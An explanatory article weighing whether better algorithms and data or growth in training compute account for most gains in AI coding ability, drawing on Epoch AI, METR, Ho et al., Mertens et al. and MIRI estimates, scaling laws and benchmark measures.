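# Better algorithms and better chips as sources of future gains in AI coding ability

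## What the claim says and how its parts are measured

Large language models can write software because the vast amount of text they learn to predict includes computer code. They complete functions and fix bugs, and the newer ones work alone on jobs that would take a programmer hours. Forecasts of how far this ability will go often rest on an argument about two inputs. AI developers keep finding better training methods and data, and chip makers keep supplying more and faster accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). The two gains multiply, so the models should keep getting better at code.

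The research institute Epoch AI, in *AI scaling*, describes AI progress as a story dominated by scale. It makes the other half of the case in *AI software progress*: better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same ability with less computation. Written out in steps, the whole argument runs:

1. A model's coding ability rises with the effective compute behind it.
2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
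3. Training compute depends on the money a developer spends on chips, on price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, after inflation), on the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice, and on the length of the training run.
4. Each of these factors will keep growing, and so will algorithmic efficiency.
5. So coding ability will keep rising.

Step 2 is a definition, and step 3 is close to bookkeeping. The disputes are about steps 1 and 4, and about the unlisted assumption that efficiency would grow just as fast if training compute stopped growing.

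### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the final version of a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. As a product of the factors in step 3,

$$C = M \times P \times U \times T$$

where $M$ is the money spent on chips, $P$ the peak speed per dollar, $U$ the share of peak speed achieved (the utilisation) and $T$ the length of the run in seconds. Take round numbers for illustration. A developer buys chips for a billion dollars, each dollar buys 30 billion operations per second at peak, the chips reach 40% of that peak, and the run lasts 100 days. The product is about $10^{26}$ FLOP. Doubling any one of the four doubles the total.

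Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* offers two methods, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's design. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch's database, applies the hardware method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Each V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30%, which gives $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak, because chips lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays.

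The other method is to count operations directly. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. This gives the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D$ the number of tokens.

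Epoch AI found that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Step 4 extends such growth into the future, but one factor behind it, the length of training runs, is nearing a limit. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, which the trend reaches around 2027. After that, further growth in compute has to come from the other three factors.

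### From compute to ability

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of text and code. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the model and its data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

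$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the error due to a finite model, and the third is the error due to finite data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to real models. Because $N$ and $D$ are raised to powers, cutting an error term by a given fraction always requires multiplying $N$ or $D$ by the same factor. With an illustrative exponent of 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves its error term, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. Researchers therefore plot ability against the logarithm of compute.

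Loss does not directly measure coding ability, which also depends on post-training and inference compute. Post-training shapes the pre-trained model further with examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Code suits this stage unusually well because a computer can run a program's tests and assign the reward without a human judge. This is called reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Inference compute is separate from training compute and is the compute a trained model uses while it works on a task. With the same training compute, a model that reasons at length may solve a problem that it fails to solve when it answers at once.

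Existing estimates of algorithmic efficiency mostly describe pre-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. This gap is serious for coding because models practise on tests during post-training.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. For example, an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. On a graph of ability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models of different sizes that share one training recipe form a rising curve. A better recipe, such as one that filters the training data more carefully, shifts the curve to the left because new models reach each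 level of ability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves shows the compute-equivalent gain, and the vertical distance shows how much more ability the same amount of compute now produces.

Algorithmic efficiency is the total gain from better methods since a reference year. If today's methods are three times as efficient as that year's, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute.

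Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turn the picture into an equation by treating the curve as a straight line:

$$\text{ability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the slope and $b$ is the quality of the recipe. When $b$ rises by $\Delta b$, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. If $k$ is 0.2 and $b$ rises by 0.22 in a year, the factor is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. If $k$ were actually 0.1, the same rise in $b$ would give a factor of about 9. Small errors in the slope therefore cause large errors in the estimated efficiency gain, which is one reason published estimates differ so much.

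"Algorithmic" is a loose name for what the graph captures, because better data also moves the curve. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of data and algorithms in their 2024 estimates. The result also depends on the benchmark. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that "the same level of performance" has to mean performance on a particular one. Ho and colleagues used the prediction of Wikipedia articles and of the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Adding a large body of well-tested code to the training data might improve a model's programming a great deal but its prediction of Wikipedia hardly at all, so an efficiency figure based on Wikipedia would miss most of the gain.

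Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also fits the definition poorly. It lowers the compute needed for abilities that larger models already have, but it doesn't help a developer working at the largest scale yet attempted to reach higher ones. Researchers therefore call the first effect catch-up progress and distinguish it from frontier progress, which raises the best ability yet reached. One common way to estimate progress is to pick a level of ability and track how much compute later models need to reach it. This measures catch-up progress, but a forecast of the best coding systems requires an estimate of frontier progress.

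The simple graph also assumes that the curve moves by the same distance everywhere. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop this assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. If $f(C)$ is constant, the old and new curves are parallel. If it grows with $C$, the curves move further apart as compute increases, and the improvement is scale-dependent, helping little in a small run and a lot in a large one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent from compute-dependent advances, and its definition of the latter allows for methods that do worse than their predecessors at small scale.

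### Splitting the credit

If effective compute is a product, how much of its growth belongs to each factor? The usual answer takes logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. When training compute grows by a factor $g_C$ and efficiency by a factor $g_A$ over the same period,

$$\text{efficiency's share} = \frac{\ln g_A}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and efficiency supplies $\ln 3 / \ln 15$, or about 41%, of the growth. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and efficiency's share rises to $\ln 10 / \ln 50$, or about 59%. These figures are illustrative, but published estimates of efficiency growth range at least from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, so the choice of estimate alone can determine which factor contributes more.

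A cruder split that compared 5 with 3 directly would change with the length of the period, because the factors are 25 and 9 after two years and 125 and 27 after three. The logarithmic share stays at 41%. Epoch AI applies the same formula to the growth of training compute, dividing it among the speed of the chips, their number and the length of the run, with utilisation as a minor fourth factor. Some published percentages are instead Shapley values, which assign each factor its average marginal contribution to the fall in loss. A share of the fall in loss need not equal a share of the growth in effective compute, so the two kinds of percentage are not comparable.

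The logarithmic sum treats the factors as independent. In the first illustration, a freeze in training compute would slow the growth of effective compute from 15 times a year to 3 times a year. But if part of that remaining growth came from running existing ideas at larger scale, the freeze would remove that part too. The factors are also linked through research. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments for the same time and money, as OpenAI pointed out in an early study of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2019. The historical record is a poor guide to how strong these links are, because developers introduced new algorithms and bigger budgets together. Ho and colleagues count that correlation among the main limits of their own estimates.

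### Measures of coding ability

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model a project and an issue from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model has to write a working fix, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves. The widely used version, described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, has 500 human-checked tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Even without flaws, its scores could not rise above 100%, and it would cover only one kind of work in one language.

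Newer benchmarks are designed to test broader jobs. APEX-SWE, described in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, has 200 tasks of two kinds. In integration tasks, the model builds and deploys a system that spans several services. In observability tasks, it debugs software using the kinds of records a running product generates. Mercor, which made the benchmark, describes these tasks as the real daily work of software engineers.

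METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

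$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time a human needs, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because the model must succeed more often. A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that the model runs for two hours.

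A time horizon has no built-in maximum, but the set of tasks used to measure it does. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and METR (2026) reported in February that the strongest models had nearly exhausted the larger set as well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

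$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

with $C$ now standing for the model's capability, $D$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ for its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how finely a benchmark separates models near that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more index points to climb from 20% to 80% on a steep benchmark and about 35 on a shallow one. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

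The software-engineering version, SWE-ECI, keeps those difficulties and slopes but re-estimates each model's capability from coding benchmarks alone. A model with a SWE-ECI above its general ECI is better at code than its overall record suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the scaling forces SWE-ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. SWE-ECI can reveal a one-off jump or a model that specializes in code, but it cannot show whether coding has improved faster than other abilities over the years.

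The measures only partly agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues found that their general capability score predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted it worse than simply guessing the average would have, although both concern software. Step 1 can be roughly quantified by combining the paper's straight line from compute to capability with its fitted link from capability to time horizon. The horizon then grows as roughly the 0.6 power of effective compute, so ten times the effective compute would lengthen it about fourfold. The slope $k$ behind that figure comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the increase ranges from a little under threefold to about five and a half times, depending on the family.

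Researchers who share these definitions still disagree about which input matters more. Some attribute most of the progress to computing power. Ho and colleagues, for example, attributed 60–95% of the gains in language modelling between 2012 and 2023 to larger models and datasets. Others attribute most of it to better algorithms and data, citing estimates such as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which puts catch-up progress far above the older figure of 3 times a year. A third group argues that nobody can separate the contributions cleanly, because the largest efficiency gains appear only as training compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues supply the main evidence for this view.

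## The case that computing power does most of the work

On the compute-first view, the best models are the best mainly because their developers trained them with more compute. People who hold this view accept that methods improve, but they point out that researchers publish good methods and rivals copy them, so the leading developers end up with similar recipes and differ mostly in how much compute they can use. A new method can even favour the developers with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models a case in which a more efficient method brings an ability within reach for the first time. Only those developers are then likely to have access to the ability, until further improvements reduce the compute it requires.

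### Where the view comes from

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that, over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made quick gains and then stalled, while others overtook them with simple methods that could use more computation. When a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models replaced methods built on human knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation kept falling exponentially, but researchers designed their methods as if the amount available were fixed.

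But Sutton's essay is partly about algorithms. Search and learning succeeded because they keep improving as computation grows, and researchers had to choose them over methods that don't. Sutton also did not estimate how much of the progress came from algorithms or from computing power.

Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's error falls as a power of its training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues followed with a formula that predicts error from the number of parameters and training tokens. These scaling laws let developers estimate what a larger training run would achieve before they paid for it, and they went on to buy larger runs. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders of compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and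 Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the behavior of developers as a sign that scale drives progress. This spending shows that developers think compute is worth its price, but not that compute accounts for most of the gains. The Google DeepMind paper itself lists algorithmic innovation as a third key factor beside compute and data.

### How fast training compute has grown

The measured growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI compared several groups of models in May 2024, and the last row of the table adds Epoch AI's latest figure.

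| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest AI models at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest AI models at any time | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models at any time | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
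| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The 9.5-fold rate is high because language models were small in 2017 and grew quickly until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Since then their training compute has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020.

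Epoch tested the trend by starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the largest training run had grown 4-fold a year from there, it would have reached $1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by March 2023, or $3 \times 10^{25}$ at 5-fold a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch estimates that its training used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Recent growth in the largest training runs is much less certain. The largest run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would exist by October 2026, but no public estimate confirms it. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It does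 not do this for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on extra inference compute, but every model it lists as a record holder on its capabilities index between November 2025 and June 2026 was a reasoning model. Estimates made from scores would be poor evidence for the compute-first view anyway, because making them requires assuming the link between compute and ability that they would be used to support.

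### A regression on 809 models

Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of the gains in language models over the preceding decade to scale. The most detailed support for the view is newer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, set out to learn whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to private techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, corrected it for guessing, and calculated training compute with the $6ND$ rule. Then they fitted one equation to all the models:

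$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where $y$ is the score as a fraction. It is zero at a score of 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. The slope $\beta_c$ is the gain from ten times more compute. The period term $\delta_t$ takes one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months and captures whatever made all models of that period better at the same compute. The study's term for this is shared algorithmic progress. The developer term $\nu_j$ captures a developer's lasting advantage, such as better data, fine-tuning or engineering. The term $\varepsilon$ captures everything specific to a single model.

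The fitted slope is 0.79, so ten times more compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by the slope converts it into a compute-equivalent gain. The last period's term, for example, is 0.692 relative to the first period, and

$$M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

Matching a given score would therefore have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last. By the same conversion, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia are about 61 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

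These factors are large, but training compute varied more. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. At the top of the sample the gap is wider still. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. By the study's figures GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. The improvement amounts to 2.5 points of log-odds, which Mertens and colleagues break down as follows:

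| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's techniques | +0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |

More compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. The last entry is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's other models.

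The headline result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a related calculation in which compute's share of the top model's score rose from 77% to 88%. The breakdown of the change in score between two models is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the level from which compute is measured. Compute's share of a single model's score does depend on that level, since the logarithm of compute has no natural zero.

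The results are quite different below the frontier. Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among major developers. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could score 15%. Among major developers, the compute it needed fell about 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ FLOP, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing about equally. Their claim about compute therefore applies to frontier progress, since they find large efficiency gains in catch-up progress.

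Some of that measured efficiency may come from compute that the regression leaves out. The $6ND$ rule counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so when a small model is distilled from a large one, the large model's compute appears as the small model's efficiency. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same problem for small models that learn from a larger model's synthetic data. The rule also omits compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used only about 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024. A supporter of the compute-first view can fairly say that the regression understates how much good methods depend on compute.

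When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute still dominated at the frontier, with a share of 75% for the first top model and 73% for the last. But methods mattered more than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute, and the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Code is at least as easy to target because it can be tested automatically, so the MATH result is probably the better guide to programming.

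### How much depends on the 5,000-fold figure

Much of the argument depends on the 5,000-fold increase, and both end points of that increase are doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses $10^{27.6}$, or about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, while Epoch AI inferred $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from benchmark scores.

Judging by the hardware OpenAI probably used, the study's figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of seven or more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that peak, the run would have used between $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Even at full peak, the largest cluster and the longest run would give only $1.4 \times 10^{27}$.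 In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You said that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs.

Correcting this error with the hardware-based range still leaves the extra compute supplying 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points, using the study's own slope. It also removes much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency, which came from the inflated compute figure. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate check that dropped all 16 models whose compute came from the same outside estimates. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and scale remains the largest contributor at +1.5. Its exact share is unclear because the components in the table for that check do not add up to the stated total.

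A bigger problem is the starting point, Llama 2 70B, which was the best model of its period in the sample but not in the world. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier, in March 2023, with about 26 times as much compute by Epoch's estimate. Part of the 5,000-fold increase is therefore the gap between a mid-sized open model and the frontier, which OpenAI had already reached. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

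With 5,000-fold growth in compute and a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, compute supplies 81% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The efficiency gain took about 1.6 years, measured between the midpoints of the periods, so it was about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing 5-fold a year, the same efficiency estimate gives compute a 56% share, which is still more than half but far below 80–90%.

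The slope is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of 0.467 for the 61 largest models from major developers, the group closest to the frontier, compared with 0.789 for the full sample. When the slope is flatter, it takes more compute to match a gain from any other source. Under the study's conversion formula, the period term for these models implies shared progress of about 51-fold, or roughly 11-fold a year. This figure is very rough because it is based on only 61 models, and overstated compute for closed models would also flatten the slope. Even so, the moderate 7.5-fold estimate depends heavily on small models.

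The regression also does not cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of methods that work better at large scale. The period term gives every model in a period the same multiplier, so the equation would attribute to compute any extra benefit that a new method brings to the largest runs. The paper tests for this by letting the slope change between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.19, so it is not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a considerably steeper slope or a flatter one.

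The results hold up with quarterly periods or a smooth time trend, so the broad periods are unlikely to have produced them. Changing the shape of the curve between compute and score also makes little difference. The choice of MMLU-Pro is a more serious limitation for forecasting software work, since neither it nor MATH tests whether a model can repair a program.

Coding results from the same months also fit poorly with the case for computing power. In its account of GPT-5, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's models had been consistently beating OpenAI's at coding. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-4.5, was trained with about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a fraction of the compute implied by GPT-4.5's hardware. More broadly, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while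 the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best rival models.

The study's most important omission is ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which Mertens and colleagues left out because their data did not include the compute a model uses while it reasons. Including them made frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. But ten models released by March 2025 are little evidence about later progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The regression therefore covers the slower-improving group, and it ends before OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute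 than GPT-4.5 and was better at code.

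## The case that better algorithms and data do most of the work

People who credit better methods (algorithms and data) rather than compute also start from models like GPT-5. They observe that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold a year, and that the best models have kept improving even when developers did not train them with much more compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that the best models had improved in this way over the preceding year. Some people who take this view think data matters more than algorithms.

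### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 less than six months later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on its capability scale and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year on that scale, so OpenAI made about a year's progress in half the time. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It used roughly $10^{26}$ FLOP, about a fifth as much as Grok 4 and just below the range implied by GPT-4.5's hardware.

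By the paper's straight-line formula, which has an average slope of 0.168, achieving the 0.56-point improvement through compute alone would have required about 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used ($e^{0.56/0.168} \approx 28$).

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got more from its compute by extending post-training than it would have by pre-training an even larger model. OpenAI had recently learned to train models to reason before they answer, and it could apply that training more quickly to a smaller base model than to one of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch expected OpenAI's training compute to rise again in later models.

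The comparison is evidence of frontier progress because GPT-5 was more capable than any earlier model. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's researchers discovered in those six months, because GPT-4.5 answered without extended reasoning and o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, had already scored 2.28. GPT-5's gain over o1 is 0.37 points. GPT-5 also uses more inference compute, which the formula does not include. Anson Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If so, the compute used for GPT-4.5 helped produce its successors.

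Estimating a yearly rate of efficiency gains requires many models released over several years, not a single pair. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. This shows that OpenAI had a more efficient recipe than xAI, not that recipes improved fivefold in a month. Improvement at that pace would compound to a gain of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

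### Early measurements

The early evidence came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI re-implemented popular open models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012 (described in Ho et al., 2024). By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. They also found a larger gain in translation, where a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute.

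Ho and colleagues did not retrain a decade of language models. They collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, added some evaluations of their own, and fitted the Hoffmann scaling law with time built into it:

$$L = E + A\,\frac{e^{-r_N t}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{e^{-r_D t}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the model's publication date, counted in years from a reference year. The rates $r_N$ and $r_D$ set how fast the two error terms shrink even if the parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ stay the same. To turn this into a rate of progress, one asks how long the data term takes to shrink by as much as it would if $D$ had doubled. The answer is

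$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{r_D}\ln 2$$

years, and the formula for the parameter term's doubling time, $T_N$, has the same form. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the two growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

For example, if better methods doubled effective data every 12 months and effective model size every 28 months, they would double effective compute every 8.4 months.

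Ho and colleagues arrived at the same figure. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which later writers usually round to 3-fold. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted results held back from the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. A later calculation on updated data gave an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The transformer alone accounted for a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

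But Ho and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to compute. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for 58% of the combined growth. The share from methods also seems to have shrunk over time. Methods accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design, to a 2016 one, but only 19% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no gain they observed in their data was even half that large.

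These data end in 2023, as MIRI points out. They don't cover the period when developers began to rely heavily on post-training, so a higher rate since then would not contradict them.

### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a general capability score, which reflects some post-training, instead of measuring how well models predict Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues tried to keep the effect of better recipes out of the slope by estimating the slope within families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. They found three usable families, all from Meta, with four models each. With the slope fixed, they calculated every model's recipe quality and measured how fast it rose among the best models. The table shows the resulting efficiency gains and the results of other methods they tried on their data.

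| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from LLaMA | 5× | 2–10× |
| Slope from Llama 2 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Slope from Llama 3.1 | 20× | 7–50× |
| Average slope of the three families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Slope from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Llama 3.1 gives the highest estimate of the three families because its scores rose least with compute. Ho and colleagues could not explain why, for example by distillation of the smaller models, and they trust this estimate less than the others.

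In the paper's central estimate, better algorithms and data contributed almost as much to progress as added training compute, or slightly more. If compute had stayed fixed, they would still have raised capability by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the 0.55 points a year that the best models gained. But the paper's range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5 points, or from less than a fifth of the progress to about nine-tenths. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show which contributed more.

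The last row of the table comes from the usual method for measuring catch-up progress, which needs no slope. A researcher finds the first model that reached a given ability, then each later model that matched it with less training compute than any before. Fitting a line to these models' training compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute needed for that ability fell.

MIRI applied this method to models released from 2023 to 2025, measuring ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Across lines drawn at every five points on the index, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards levels with more data was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. Overall, MIRI judges the rate to be about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

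The individual lines range from a 2-fold fall at one level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch's estimate, but the state of the art had not improved that much in a week. A critic objected that the average was high mainly because of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim.

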